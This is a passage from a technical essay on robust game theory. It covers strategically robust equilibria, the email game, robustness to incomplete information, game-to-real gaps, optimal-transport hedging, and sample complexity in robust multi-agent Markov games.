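If it means that no payoff changes by more than a small amount η, they prove that no equilibrium passes. Suppose a single player chooses x between 0 and 1 and receives x, so the best choice is 1. Subtract ηe^(2(x−1)/η) from the payoff. No payoff falls by more than η, but the slope at x = 1 changes from 1 to −1, so 1 is no longer the best choice or an equilibrium. The new optimum is only 0.35η lower, and moving there gains the player just 0.15η.

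Lotidis and colleagues therefore compare games by the slopes of each player's payoff in its own action. Under this measure, an equilibrium is strategically robust exactly when every feasible move away from it lowers payoffs at a rate of at least some m > 0 per unit of distance. This is possible only at a corner of the set of strategy profiles. At an interior equilibrium the slopes are zero, so an arbitrarily small change in them moves the optimum. The duopoly's Nash equilibrium is interior and therefore not robust, even though it moves only slightly when the payoffs change slightly. Strict equilibria of finite games are robust, including the shop's nominal equilibrium.

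Suppose payoffs are concave in each player's own action and their slopes vary continuously with the uncertain parameters. Then, by the same test, when δ is small enough, every payoff function in the set still falls as a player moves away from a strategically robust equilibrium. That equilibrium is therefore also a robust-optimization equilibrium, and epsilon is exactly zero.

Strategic robustness also affects what players can learn. Lotidis and colleagues study "follow the regularized leader", a family of learning algorithms. Each player keeps a running total of the payoff slopes it has observed and chooses the action that does best against that total, minus a penalty, called a regularizer, that keeps its choices from swinging too sharply. If the players start close enough to a strategically robust equilibrium and use a small enough constant step size, they converge to it with probability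 as close to 1 as desired, despite noise in the slopes. The same holds when they observe only their own payoffs and must estimate the slopes. With a standard entropy regularizer and action sets with flat sides, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks exponentially.

This is because the slopes near such an equilibrium all push the running total the same way, so the noise averages out. An interior equilibrium has no such push, and with a constant step size and persistent noise, the probability of converging to an interior equilibrium is zero. Play may or may not converge to a corner that fails the test. For example, in a one-player game with payoff −¾x^(4/3) on the interval from 0 to 1, the best choice is 0, but the slope there is zero. Play converges to 0 with probability 1 under one regularizer and with probability 0 under another.

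In the shop at δ = 0.5, the same payoff table is the worst case for every strategy, so these results apply directly to agents trained on worst-case payoffs. Both pure equilibria are strict in that table, and each attracts agents that start near it. The mixed equilibrium is interior, so the agents will not settle there.

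## When the uncertainty is about other agents' payoffs

So far the warehouse agent has known how much the buying agent distrusts its scores. It needs this only to predict the order, because its best reply to a given order doesn't depend on what that order is worth to the buying agent.

The same is true in any game, because a player's best reply depends only on its own payoffs and on what the others do. The bound on epsilon, which Crespi and colleagues express through the opportunity cost of uncertainty, therefore applies to players who are uncertain about their own payoffs. It requires each player to reply to what the others actually do, and robust game theory justifies this by assuming that everyone knows everyone's uncertainty set.

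### Wrong predictions

Suppose the warehouse agent wrongly believes that the buying agent trusts its scores. It clears space for a large order, but the buying agent is cautious and places a small one. The warehouse agent gets 3 instead of the 8 it expected. Keeping the shelves full would have given it 6, so its deviation gain is 3, although its own payoffs are exactly right and the bound would give 0.

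A weaker bound still holds. Let r be the player's largest shortfall, and let K be the most that its payoff from any one strategy changes when the others' actual strategies replace the predicted ones. Against the predicted strategies, the player could gain at most r by deviating. Moving to the actual strategies changes each of the two payoffs in that comparison by at most K, so

deviation gain ≤ r + 2K.

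For the warehouse agent, r is 0. K is 5 because the payoff from clearing space falls from 8 to 3. The limit is 10, well above the actual gain of 3. Better data on the agent's own scores can reduce r but not K. Wrong predictions are harmless only when they don't affect the player's choice. For example, the cautious buying agent orders small whatever it expects the warehouse to do.

### Private information

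Aghassi and Bertsimas extended their model to players with private information. Each player's type represents everything it knows privately, and its strategy specifies an action, or a mix of actions, for each type it might have. Given its type, a player chooses the mix with the best worst-case expected payoff over all combinations of payoffs and opponents' types that it considers possible. An opponent's type determines what that opponent does, so players now plan for the worst behaviour that the others' strategies allow as well as the worst payoffs.

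Suppose only the buying agent knows whether it has checked its scores for large orders. If it has, it found them accurate, and it orders large whatever the warehouse does. If it has not, the scores could be off by 4 points, and it orders small. The warehouse agent has to prepare for both cases, so it keeps the shelves full with probability 5/9.

The warehouse agent would choose this same mix if it feared the worst about the order itself, which the basic model ruled out. Once the buying agent has private information, others can no longer predict its behaviour from what everyone knows. The warehouse agent's deviation gain is then 1.33 if the order is small and 3.33 if it is large, though the agent is again certain of its own payoffs. A Bayesian warehouse agent would need a probability for each type, and would clear space unless it thought a small order at least twice as likely as a large one.

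With finitely many types and bounded uncertainty sets, an equilibrium still exists, because we can treat each type as a separate player and repeat the earlier proof. But the players have to know which types are possible and what each type plans to do.

### The email game

Real agents may also be unsure what the others know, or what the others think they know. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that even very slight doubt of this kind can matter. The numbers below come from the version in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007), except that messages here are more reliable.

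Two agents each decide whether to switch to a new system or stay with the old one. An agent that stays gets a payoff of 0. An agent that switches gets θ if the other also switches and θ − 1 if it does not. When θ is 0.4, both switching and both staying are strict equilibria, and both agents prefer the first. An agent should switch only if it thinks the other is at least 60% likely to switch.

The value of θ is equally likely to be 0.4 or −0.4, and at −0.4 an agent does better by staying, whatever the other does. Only agent 1 sees θ. If θ is 0.4, agent 1's computer sends a message to agent 2's. Each computer automatically answers every message it receives, but every message has a 1% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. The agents then choose, each knowing only how many messages its own computer sent and received.

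1. If θ is −0.4, agent 1 stays.
2. If agent 2 has received nothing, there is a 99% chance that θ is −0.4 and agent 1 is staying. Agent 2 stays too.
3. Suppose agent 1 has seen that θ is 0.4 but has received no answer. Either its message went missing or the answer did, and the first is slightly more likely, because an answer can go missing only if the message arrived. So there is a 50.3% chance that agent 2 has received nothing and is staying. The chance that agent 2 switches is at most 49.7%, and agent 1 stays.
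4. Suppose agent 2 has received one message but no answer to its reply. By the same reasoning, agent 1 is more likely than not in the position of step 3. Agent 2 stays.

The argument repeats for any number of messages, so the agents never switch. When θ is 0.4, the computers send about 100 messages on average before one is lost. By then both agents know θ, each knows that the other knows it, and so on through dozens of layers, yet they behave as if they had never exchanged a message. More reliable messages wouldn't change this, since the proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* leaves the loss rate as a variable.

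The result depends on agents choosing exact best replies after they see their message counts. Suppose instead that each agent plans to switch whenever it knows that θ is 0.4. Only agent 1 can gain by departing from this plan, and only in the position of step 3, where staying would raise its payoff by 0.10. It is in that position about 1% of the time, so its average gain is 0.001. Judged before the exchange begins, the plan is a 0.001-Nash equilibrium, and it gives each agent an average payoff of nearly 0.2 instead of 0. An epsilon averaged over all situations can therefore be small even when an agent could gain much more in a rare one.

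*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* shows that players can also coordinate if a mediator informs both of them symmetrically and messages fail rarely enough. With the payoffs above, suppose the mediator sends each agent one message when θ is 0.4. An agent that receives its message knows that the other has received one too, unless the other agent's message was lost, so switching is worthwhile at any loss rate up to 40%.

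### A small chance of different payoffs

*The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) calls a Nash equilibrium robust if every nearby game of incomplete information has an equilibrium with nearly the same behaviour. In a nearby game, with high probability, each player knows that its own payoffs are the original ones. In the remaining cases the payoffs can be completely different.

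Even a unique and strict equilibrium can fail this test. In an example by Kajii and Morris, three players in a circle each choose Heads, Tails or Safe. Safe always pays 0.25. A player who chooses Heads or Tails gets 1 if the previous player in the circle chose the opposite face, −1 if that player chose the same face and 0 if that player chose Safe. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose Safe.

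Now suppose a computer draws a whole number from 1 to 3,000 at random and tells each player only which block of three it falls in. Player 1's blocks are 1–3, 4–6 and so on. Player 2's start one number later (2–4, 5–7) and player 3's start two numbers later (3–5, 6–8), with shorter blocks at the ends. The payoffs are the original ones unless the number is 1, 2 or 3, which happens 0.1% of the time. In that case, player 1 does best with Heads whatever the others do.

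When player 2 learns that the number is 2, 3 or 4, it assigns probability 2/3 to player 1 choosing Heads. Tails then has an expected payoff of at least 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, which is more than Safe gives. So when player 3 learns that the number is 3, 4 or 5, it assigns probability at least 2/3 to player 2 choosing Tails, and it chooses Heads. When player 1 learns that the number is 4, 5 or 6, it chooses Tails for the same reason. The same reasoning applies up to 3,000, so no player chooses Safe.

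Here too, allowing a small epsilon would preserve the original equilibrium. If everyone chose Safe except player 1 on the numbers 1 to 3, no player could gain more than 0.001 on average by deviating. In general, the other players depart from the original equilibrium only as often as the payoffs differ, so a player's average gain is at most the probability that the payoffs differ times the range of its original payoffs.

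Kajii and Morris also show that an exact equilibrium is robust in their sense if the game has no other correlated equilibrium. A second sufficient condition is that the probabilities pᵢ add up to less than 1 across the players, where pᵢ is the probability player i must assign to the others playing their part before its own part is certain to be a best reply. In the email game with θ at 0.4, pᵢ is 0.4 for staying and 0.6 for switching. The totals for the two agents are 0.8 and 1.2, so both staying is robust. Kajii and Morris also show that a typical game with two players and two actions has exactly one robust equilibrium.

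We can apply Kajii and Morris's test to the shop when the possible error on large orders is between 1 and 3 points, where the worst-case payoffs have two strict equilibria. At level δ, the buying agent orders large only if the probability that the warehouse clears space is at least (4δ − 1)/2, and the warehouse agent clears space only if the probability of a large order is at least 1/3. The nominal equilibrium passes the test when these two thresholds add up to less than 1, which happens when δ is below 7/12, an error of about 2.3 points. Above that, the cautious profile passes instead.

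Their nearby games are unusual because players' private signals are closely linked and because payoffs can change drastically, though rarely. Kajii and Morris note that all strict equilibria would be robust if the signals were independent. If every possible payoff is instead close to its nominal value, a strict equilibrium can be an ex post equilibrium, as shown earlier. When it is, no player has a reason to deviate, whatever they believe about the others' payoffs.

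### Predictions that survive any beliefs

Weinstein and Yildiz reach a more pessimistic conclusion because they define a small change differently. They call two situations close if the players' beliefs agree, or nearly agree, up to a high order, where first-order beliefs are about the payoffs, second-order beliefs are about the other players' first-order beliefs, and so on. Their results concern rationalizable actions. An action is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief in which the other players also choose rationalizable actions.

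In their version of the email game, half of all messages go missing, and they also run it in reverse. If the alternative value of θ is 1.2 instead of −0.4, an agent that sees this value does better by switching whatever the other does. An agent whose last message has gone unanswered then gives a probability of two thirds to the other switching. That is more than the 60% it needs, so it switches too, and so does everyone else. An agent that has exchanged 20 messages has almost the same beliefs in both versions, but it must stay in one and switch in the other. (With a 1% loss rate the reverse chain breaks, because the probability is then only 50.3%.)

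Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this holds generally. For any rationalizable action, a small change in beliefs can make it the only rationalizable one, and it remains so after further small changes. So the only predictions that hold in all nearby situations are those that hold for every rationalizable strategy. Selecting the risk-dominant equilibrium, or any other, yields no further robust predictions. Kajii and Morris reach a different conclusion about the reverse email game because they compare probabilities before anyone receives information, when θ is 1.2 with probability one half. Their approach makes sense when agents' situations come from a known distribution, while Weinstein and Yildiz have in mind an analyst who sees only some of the agents' current beliefs.

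The theorem assumes that every action is strictly best under some possible payoffs. In practice, this means that the players share no certain knowledge about payoffs. Penta (2013) argues that this makes the test unnecessarily demanding in many settings. In the shop, for example, everyone may know for certain that clearing space for a small order wastes effort.

When a game has only one rationalizable outcome, small changes in beliefs do not alter it, so higher-order beliefs do not always matter. With the shop's worst-case payoffs, the buying agent has a dominant action whenever the possible error on large orders is below 1 point or above 3, and the warehouse agent can work out its best reply. Between 1 and 3 points, every action is rationalizable, and the prediction depends on what the agents believe about each other's caution.

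### Predicted and realised payoffs

Engineers often compute an agent's strategy in advance from a model of the other agents. Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Game-to-Real Gap*, study what happens when each agent has a different model. Player i knows its own cost function Jᵢ but has to guess the others'. It solves for the Nash equilibrium u⁽ⁱ⁾ of the game it imagines and plays its own part. The actual profile u° combines one part from each player's solution, and the game-to-real gap is

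Jᵢ(u°) − Jᵢ(u⁽ⁱ⁾),

the player's realised cost minus the cost it predicted.

Take two players who choose numbers u and v. The first has the cost

u²/2 − u(0.99v + e),

and the second has the same cost with u and v swapped. The constant e is 1 for the first player and 0.99 for the second, but each assumes that the other shares its own value. The first player solves u = 0.99u + 1 and chooses 100. The second solves v = 0.99v + 0.99 and chooses 99.

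The first player predicted a cost of −5,000 and gets −4,901, a gap of 99. Its best reply to the second player's action of 99 is 99.01, and switching to that would gain only 0.49. The profile is therefore a 0.49-Nash equilibrium in which one player's prediction is off by about 200 times epsilon. (The second player does better than it predicted, by 98.) In games of this kind, if a player choosing u expects the other to choose Δ more than it actually does, the gap is 0.99uΔ and the deviation gain is (0.99Δ)²/2, so only the gap grows with the player's own action.

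Ferguson and colleagues prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large in network games with quadratic costs like these, however closely the players' models agree. Proposition 1 covers disagreements about e and Proposition 2 covers disagreements about P, the matrix of links between players. The cause is feedback. Equilibrium actions are (I − P)⁻¹e, and when I − P is nearly singular, a small change in e moves them a long way. If the players' estimates of e differ by at most d, the gap is at most

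d‖e⁽ⁱ⁾‖ Σⱼ‖Pᵢⱼ‖ / σ²,

where e⁽ⁱ⁾ is player i's own estimate of everyone's e and σ is the smallest singular value of I − P. In the example σ is 0.01 and the bound is 198, twice the actual gap. With links of 0.5 instead of 0.99, the players would choose 2 and 1.98, and the first player's gap would be 0.02.

Feedback also raises the costs and payoffs themselves, so these results are less alarming than they sound. A gap of 99 is about 2% of the predicted cost, and the gap when the links are 0.5 is 1%. In the ring of three players used to prove Proposition 1, the gap grows without limit as the links approach full strength, but it shrinks to nothing as a share of the predicted cost. Proposition 2 is stated for all three players, but its printed proof calculates the gap for only one, and with the proof's numbers the other two gaps are zero. The proposition still holds for all three if they have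 the same positive e.

The relative gap can be large when the players' values of e nearly cancel out. For example, suppose the links are still 0.99, the first player's e is 1 and the second's is −1.01, but the first thinks the second's is −1 and the second thinks the first's is 0.99. They choose about 0.50 and −1.50. The first player expected a cost of −0.13 but ends up with 0.37, so errors of only 0.01 turn its expected gain into a loss. Its deviation gain is again 0.49, which is larger than the 0.13 it expected to gain.

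The most valuable information can also be hard to identify. In a ten-player network, Ferguson and colleagues compare two mistakes of the same size by player 4. A mistake about player 5, the most central player by a standard measure, produces a gap of 3.11, while one about player 3, who is less central, produces a gap of 3.78. The gap depends on how much the mistake changes player 4's predictions of how the players who directly affect it will act, including how they respond to everyone else.

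### Hedging against behaviour

If an agent cannot model every reason why the others might surprise it, it can hedge against the surprises themselves. Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, define a strategically robust equilibrium as a profile in which each player's strategy maximizes its worst-case payoff over all behaviour by the others that is close to what they actually do. (Lotidis and colleagues use nearly the same term for a different property.) Payoffs are known, so the only uncertainty is about actions. In symbols, each player's strategy sᵢ maximizes

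min over q in B(s₋ᵢ) of uᵢ(sᵢ, q),

where B(s₋ᵢ) contains every distribution of the others' actions within a distance r of s₋ᵢ.

The distance comes from optimal transport, which measures how much probability must move between actions, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. If every two actions are a distance of 1 apart, r is the share of probability that can move. A set with r = 0.1 around "always wait" then includes every strategy that waits at least 90% of the time. The designer can also set unequal distances, so that a slightly larger order, for example, counts as a smaller deviation than a huge one. The set includes deviations that several opponents make together.

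When r is 0, these equilibria are Nash equilibria. When r is large enough to allow any behaviour, each player uses its security strategy, which gives the best guaranteed payoff whatever the others do. In finite two-player zero-sum games, Nash equilibrium strategies and security strategies coincide, so r has no effect. Lanzetti and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for every r in finite games, and in games with closed and bounded action sets and continuous payoffs. Their proof uses the same kind of fixed-point argument as the proof for robust-optimization equilibria. They also show that finding such an equilibrium is no harder, in terms of complexity class, than finding a Nash equilibrium.

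The earlier bound on epsilon also applies here, because the set always includes the others' actual strategies. If the others' actions can change a player's payoff from any one action by at most R, and r is a share of probability, the player can gain at most rR by deviating.

Massimo Marinacci's ambiguous games, from 2000, also concern doubt about behaviour, but the doubt is part of each player's beliefs, which are weights that need not add up like probabilities. In a simple case, a player gives weight 1 − a to its prediction and a to the worst possible outcome. A warehouse agent that predicts a large order would then value cleared space at 8(1 − a) + 3a. A transport set with r = a gives the same value here, but it can also make some deviations closer than others, and it is centred on the opponents' actual strategy instead of a belief about it.

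In one experiment by Lanzetti and colleagues, a self-driving car approaches a father and daughter at the roadside. The car can maintain its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. In one Nash equilibrium, the car maintains its speed and the family waits, but if the family crosses anyway, the payoffs are −50 for the car and −100 for the family. In another, the car stops and the family crosses. A third uses mixed strategies. If both sides play their security strategies, the car stops and the family waits.

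At r = 0.03, the equilibrium in which the car slows down and the family waits replaces the one in which the car maintains its speed. It is the only equilibrium from r = 0.11 to r = 0.65, and from r = 0.66 only the security strategies remain. Once 3% of pedestrians cross when they should wait, slowing down gives the car a higher average payoff than maintaining its speed, with less variation.

Hedging can even raise everyone's payoffs when nobody deviates. In the inspection game, a worker either works or shirks and a manager either inspects or does not. The worker gets 5 for working, 10 for shirking without an inspection and 0 for shirking with one. If the worker works, the manager gets 0 for inspecting and 5 for not inspecting. If the worker shirks, the manager gets −5 for inspecting and −10 for not inspecting. Solving the game for several values of r gives the following results.

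| r | Chance of shirking | Chance of inspection | Worker's payoff | Manager's payoff | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 40% | 5.4 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 25% | 5.63 | 0.63 | 1.88 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The manager plans for more shirking than actually occurs, so it would always inspect unless the worker shirked less than half the time. The worker plans for more inspections than actually occur, so a lower chance of inspection is enough to deter shirking. Each gains from the other's restraint but could gain more by abandoning its own, so epsilon rises along with the payoffs. Lanzetti and colleagues find similar improvements in a game about contributing to a public good and in a road network where access to an extra link slows drivers down.

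They call this effect "coordination via robustification", and in a market it closely resembles collusion. In a two-firm Cournot game, they show that hedging against the rival's output has the same effect as a higher production cost. Suppose each firm's profit per unit is 3 minus the two firms' total output. At the Nash equilibrium, both firms produce 1 and earn 1. If each firm plans for its rival to produce 0.75 more than the rival actually does, both produce 0.75 and earn 1.125, the same as if they split a monopoly equally. Customers then pay a higher price and buy less.

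Hedging can also greatly reduce payoffs when players reinforce each other's actions. In the game with links of 0.99, suppose both players know that e is 1 for each of them. At the Nash equilibrium, both choose 100 and have a cost of −5,000. Now suppose each plans for the other to choose 1 less than the other actually does, which matches the size of the first player's prediction error in the earlier example. Each lowers its choice, which gives the other a reason to go lower still, until both choose 1 and have a cost of −1.49. The original error left the first player's payoff 2% below its prediction, while hedging against an error of that size reduces both players' payoffs by more than 99.9%.

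## Games played over many steps

So far the shop has placed a single order. A real buying agent orders every day, and today's order affects tomorrow's stock. Such an agent can be wrong about both its rewards and how its actions change the shop.

### Robust Markov games

A Markov game runs for H steps, where H is the horizon. At each step the game is in some state, such as the current stock, and the players choose actions at the same time. The state and the actions determine each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. A policy specifies how a player chooses, possibly at random, in every state at every step. Its payoff is the player's expected total reward. When play has no fixed end, a discount factor γ below 1 can keep the total finite by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ.

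In a robust Markov game, each player considers a set of models around a nominal model, the best guess of the rewards and transition probabilities. The player judges a joint policy by its lowest expected total reward over that set. Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall (2011) extended Aghassi and Bertsimas's robust games in this way. *Roping in Uncertainty* (McMahan, Artiglio and Xie, 2024) studies a version in which each player's policy must be a worst-case best reply from every state at every step, including states that play never reaches.

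Players can usually find their worst-case values by working backwards from the last step. Write Vₕ(s) for a player's worst-case total from step h onwards in state s, with V equal to zero after the last step. Then

Vₕ(s) = average over joint actions a of [lowest reward at (s, a) + lowest expected value of Vₕ₊₁ after (s, a)].

The robust Bellman equation turns a game of 100 steps into a series of one-shot games, one for each state and step, whose payoffs include the value of later steps.

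### Separate worst cases

The equation assumes that the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning it is a product of separate sets, so the worst case in one state doesn't restrict the worst case in another. Suppose a single unknown t, between −1 and 1, sets a reward of t on the first day and −t on the second. The total is always 0, but a player working backwards would assume a reward of −1 on each day and get a total of −2. Without rectangularity, the worst case for tomorrow depends on the worst case for today, so a state has no worst-case value independent of other states.

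McMahan and colleagues mostly use s-rectangular sets, which are separate for each state and step. The more restrictive (s, a)-rectangular sets, which the equation above assumes, are also separate for each joint action. With these sets, randomizing does not hedge against reward errors, because every joint action can have its lowest reward at once. An s-rectangular set can link the errors of different actions, so the coin toss that protected a player in the one-shot game can still help.

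Rectangularity simplifies computation but is often unrealistic. A reward model that overrates large orders on Monday probably overrates them on Tuesday too, and assuming rectangularity makes a model whose errors offset each other look much worse than it is.

### How the bound grows

A policy is a strategy in one very large game, so the one-shot bound applies: epsilon is at most the largest shortfall on any deviation. If no reward can be more than r below its nominal value, no total over H steps can be more than rH below, and

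ε ≤ rH.

With discounting, the shortfalls add up to at most r + γr + γ²r + …, so ε ≤ r/(1 − γ). For r = 0.01, ε is at most 1 over 100 undiscounted steps, and a discount factor of 0.99 gives the same bound. This part of the argument doesn't require rectangularity.

Epsilon can come very close to this limit. Suppose that at each of 100 steps an agent can take a sure 0 or an option with a nominal reward of 0.0099 that might be 0.01 lower. A cautious agent declines the option every time and gives up a total nominal reward of 0.99. If the stakes also grow with the number of steps, epsilon is no larger as a share of the total than it was in a single step. Epsilon's growth matters more when the main reward comes only once. If an agent gets 1 for finishing a task and small, uncertain rewards for progress, 100 errors of 0.01 can add up to as much as the task is worth.

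In the one-shot game, uncertainty that lowered every payoff by the same amount had no effect on equilibrium. This remains true over many steps if every policy lasts for the same number of steps, but not if an agent can stop early. For example, an agent that expects a reward of 0.005 per step, with a possible error of 0.01, has a worst-case reward of −0.005 per step. If stopping gives a certain reward of 0, the agent will stop immediately, losing an expected reward of 0.5 over 100 steps.

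Errors in the transition probabilities can do more damage, because reaching the wrong state affects all later rewards. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and up to a share ρ of the probability of the next state could be in the wrong place. After step h there are H − h rewards left, so the best and worst next states differ in value by at most H − h. If Dₕ is the largest possible shortfall from step h onwards, then

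Dₕ ≤ ρ(H − h) + Dₕ₊₁, and so ε ≤ D₁ ≤ ρH(H − 1)/2.

For 100 steps and ρ = 0.01, the bound is 49.5, about half of the highest possible total. With discounting, the same argument gives ε ≤ γρ/(1 − γ)².

For example, a machine earns 1 a day for 100 days. It nominally never breaks down, but it might have a 1% chance each day of breaking down for good. Its worst-case total is 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹⁹, or 63.4, so a cautious owner would sell it for a sure 64 and give up a nominal 36. The bound is higher than this loss because it ignores how the worst case narrows the differences between states. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, shows that worst-case values in different states never differ by more than 1/ρ. Using Wang's step-by-step limits in the recursion gives exactly the machine's shortfall, 100 − 63.4 = 36.6.

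Epsilon can grow with the square of the horizon only if mistakes have lasting consequences. If ending up in the wrong state never reduces total later reward by more than c, the bound is only ρc(H − 1). For a machine that always works again after one lost day, c is 1 and epsilon is at most 0.99. Designers of long-running systems can therefore reduce epsilon by making errors easier to recover from, even without improving their model of the system.

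### Two nearly identical cities

*Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) uses a game about illegal fishing to show how a small change in the environment can alter an equilibrium. In each round, a fisherman either fishes legally and loses 1, or fishes illegally and loses 20 if he is punished and nothing otherwise. The chance of punishment is p, whether or not the police officer patrols. The officer does better to patrol if the fishing is illegal and to stay at the station if it is legal. The state is the number of punishments so far, and the fisherman loses his licence when it reaches 100.

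Fishing illegally loses the fisherman 20p on average, so he breaks the law if p is below 0.05. In city A, where p is 0.049, the equilibrium is for him to fish illegally and the officer to patrol, and he eventually loses his licence. In city B, where p is 0.051, he fishes legally and the officer never patrols. If both players allow for an error of 0.005 in p, the robust equilibrium is legal fishing without patrols in both cities.

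Shi and colleagues' example doesn't show the "catastrophic drop" in payoffs that they warn of when the environment differs from the simulator. If the players bring city A's equilibrium to city B, the fisherman's cost is 1.02 per round when it could be 1, and the officer is already playing a best reply. Over the roughly 2,000 rounds it takes to collect 100 punishments, the fisherman could gain only about 40 by deviating, or 2% of his costs. The game's rewards also include no penalty for losing the licence. As in the shop example, a profile can be nearly stable and still lead to a very different outcome.

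Caution also lowers payoffs here. In city A, the robust equilibrium reduces the fisherman's nominal payoff by only 0.02 per round, but the officer's payoff falls from 2.90 to 1. Behaviour still changes suddenly, but at a threshold of 0.045 instead of 0.05, so two cities with nominal values of 0.044 and 0.046 would have different robust equilibria.

### Robustness as regularization

Training algorithms often subtract a penalty, or regularizer, from the reward to keep policies from becoming too extreme. McMahan and colleagues prove that solving a robust Markov game with s-rectangular uncertainty is equivalent to solving a regularized version of the nominal game. For uncertain rewards, the penalty in each state is the largest amount by which the possible errors could lower the player's expected reward there. This is the shortfall from the one-shot bound, so a robust player maximizes

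nominal payoff − shortfall.

For uncertain transitions, the penalty also depends on the values of later states.

The equivalence is most useful for finding what kind of error a familiar regularizer protects against. Entropy regularization adds a bonus of τ times the entropy of the player's strategy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), which is highest when the player uses all its actions equally often. McMahan and colleagues match this bonus to an uncertainty set that changes with the player's policy. They print the set's lower end as τ log π(a), which has the wrong sign and would subtract the bonus instead of adding it.

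A fixed set of reward errors also works. Suppose each of a player's A actions has an error e(a) added to its reward, and the set contains every combination of errors for which the average of exp(−e(a)/τ) over the actions is at most 1. One action's nominal reward can then be too high only if another's is too low. The worst case for a policy π is e(a) = −τ log(Aπ(a)), which lowers the rewards of the actions that the player uses most. The worst-case reward equals the nominal reward plus the entropy bonus, minus the constant τ log A. No reward can fall by more than that constant, so epsilon is at most τ log A per step. With two actions and τ = 0.01, that is 0.007 per step, or 0.7 over 100 steps.

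Developers of language models usually penalize the KL divergence from a reference policy μ instead. The same calculation then weights each action by μ(a), and the score of an action could be too high by as much as τ log(1/μ(a)). Training with this penalty therefore allows for the largest errors in the scores of actions that the reference policy rarely takes.

### Why robust equilibria are hard to compute

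Two-player zero-sum games are normally easy to solve, even with many actions. McMahan and colleagues prove that this is no longer true when the rewards are uncertain, even with one step and (s, a)-rectangular sets. To see why in the shop example, we can subtract 8 from all its payoffs, which does not change its equilibrium.

| | Warehouse keeps shelves | Warehouse clears space |
|---|---|---|
| **Small order** | −2, −2 | −3, −5 |
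| **Large order** | −1, −6 | 0, 0 |

In a different game, every nominal payoff is 0, so the game is zero-sum and every profile is an equilibrium. If each agent fears that its own payoff could be as low as the table shows, the worst-case payoffs are the numbers in the table, and the robust equilibrium of this game is the equilibrium of the shop game. The same construction turns any two-player game into a robust zero-sum game. An efficient method for robust zero-sum games would therefore also find Nash equilibria in all two-player games, a problem that is PPAD-hard and for which nobody knows an efficient method. When transitions are uncertain, finding a robust equilibrium is already PPAD-hard with two states and two steps.

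McMahan and colleagues also identify a tractable class of games, in which each player's penalty is the sum of one part that depends only on its own strategy and another that depends only on its opponent's. Both parts must be strongly convex and easy to compute. Entropy penalties meet these conditions. In a one-shot game, a player cannot influence the part that depends on its opponent's strategy, so replacing that part with any other function of the opponent's strategy leaves the player's best replies unchanged. Replacing it with a bonus equal to the opponent's own penalty makes the two players' payoffs add up to zero again, so standard methods can solve the game in polynomial time.

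Their Theorem 4.3 extends this result to games with many steps, but it needs a further condition. The extension works if the players' actions have no effect on the next state. When actions do affect the next state, they can also affect which penalties the players will face there. For example, suppose each cell of the table leads to its own second state, where the players have nothing left to decide, the nominal reward is 0 and the players fear the losses shown. These fixed penalties split into parts trivially, but the choice at the first step is the shop's game again. (Adding a tiny strongly convex term to each penalty would satisfy the formal definition and change very little.)

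### Learning from samples

In practice, developers have to estimate even the nominal transition probabilities. In the simplest setting, they have a simulator that samples a next state for any state and joint action they choose. The question is how many samples they need to find a joint policy in which every player is within η of its best worst-case payoff. By the earlier argument, the epsilon of such a policy in the nominal game is at most the bound for exact equilibria plus η.

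Shi and colleagues give an algorithm that estimates the transition probabilities for every joint action and then works backwards. With S states and Aᵢ actions for player i, it needs about

S · H³ · D · (A₁ × A₂ × … ) / η²

samples, where D is the smaller of H and 1/ρ, and ρ is the smallest share of probability that any player thinks could be misplaced. The comparable figure for ordinary Markov games has H in place of D, so robustness requires no extra samples and can even save some, because the worst case narrows the differences between states. The trouble is the product of the action counts, which grows exponentially with the number of players. Shi and colleagues also prove a lower bound that contains only the largest action count, which left open whether the product was necessary.

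Wang's paper, from November 2026, shows that it is not, at least for a weaker kind of equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a mediator recommends actions, and no player can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendations. A player might still want to refuse a particular recommendation after seeing it. Wang's algorithm needs about

S · A* · H⁵ · D⁴ / η⁴

samples, where A* is the largest number of actions that any one player has.

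It also works backwards. In each state the players repeatedly play the one-shot game and adjust their strategies, and they need the simulator only for the joint actions they play. All the players learn from the same batch of samples. A batch is necessary because a single sample gives a biased estimate of the worst case. Suppose two equally likely joint actions lead to states worth 0 and 1, and half of the probability could be misplaced. Calculating the worst case for each transition separately gives 0 and ½, which average ¼. Averaging the two transitions first gives an even chance of each state, and misplacing half of the probability then reduces the value to 0. Wang proves that the bias shrinks with the square root of the batch size and doesn't depend on the number of states. The target accuracy at each step is η/(2H), which keeps the total error within η and is one reason why the powers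 of H and η are so high.

The following numbers ignore constants and logarithmic factors. They assume 5 actions per agent, 100 steps, ρ = 0.1 and η = 1.

| Agents | Joint actions | Samples per state, Shi and colleagues | Samples per state, Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 2.5 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 12 | 2.4 × 10⁸ | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 20 | 9.5 × 10¹³ | 9.5 × 10²⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |

Wang's method needs fewer samples with 12 or more agents, but 5 × 10¹⁴ samples per state is far too many for practical use. The result is important because it removes the exponential growth, which earlier methods had done only by changing the uncertainty set or adding other conditions. Nash equilibria are harder to learn. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026), which uses linear approximations to handle large numbers of states, notes that learning one can take exponentially many samples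 even without robustness.

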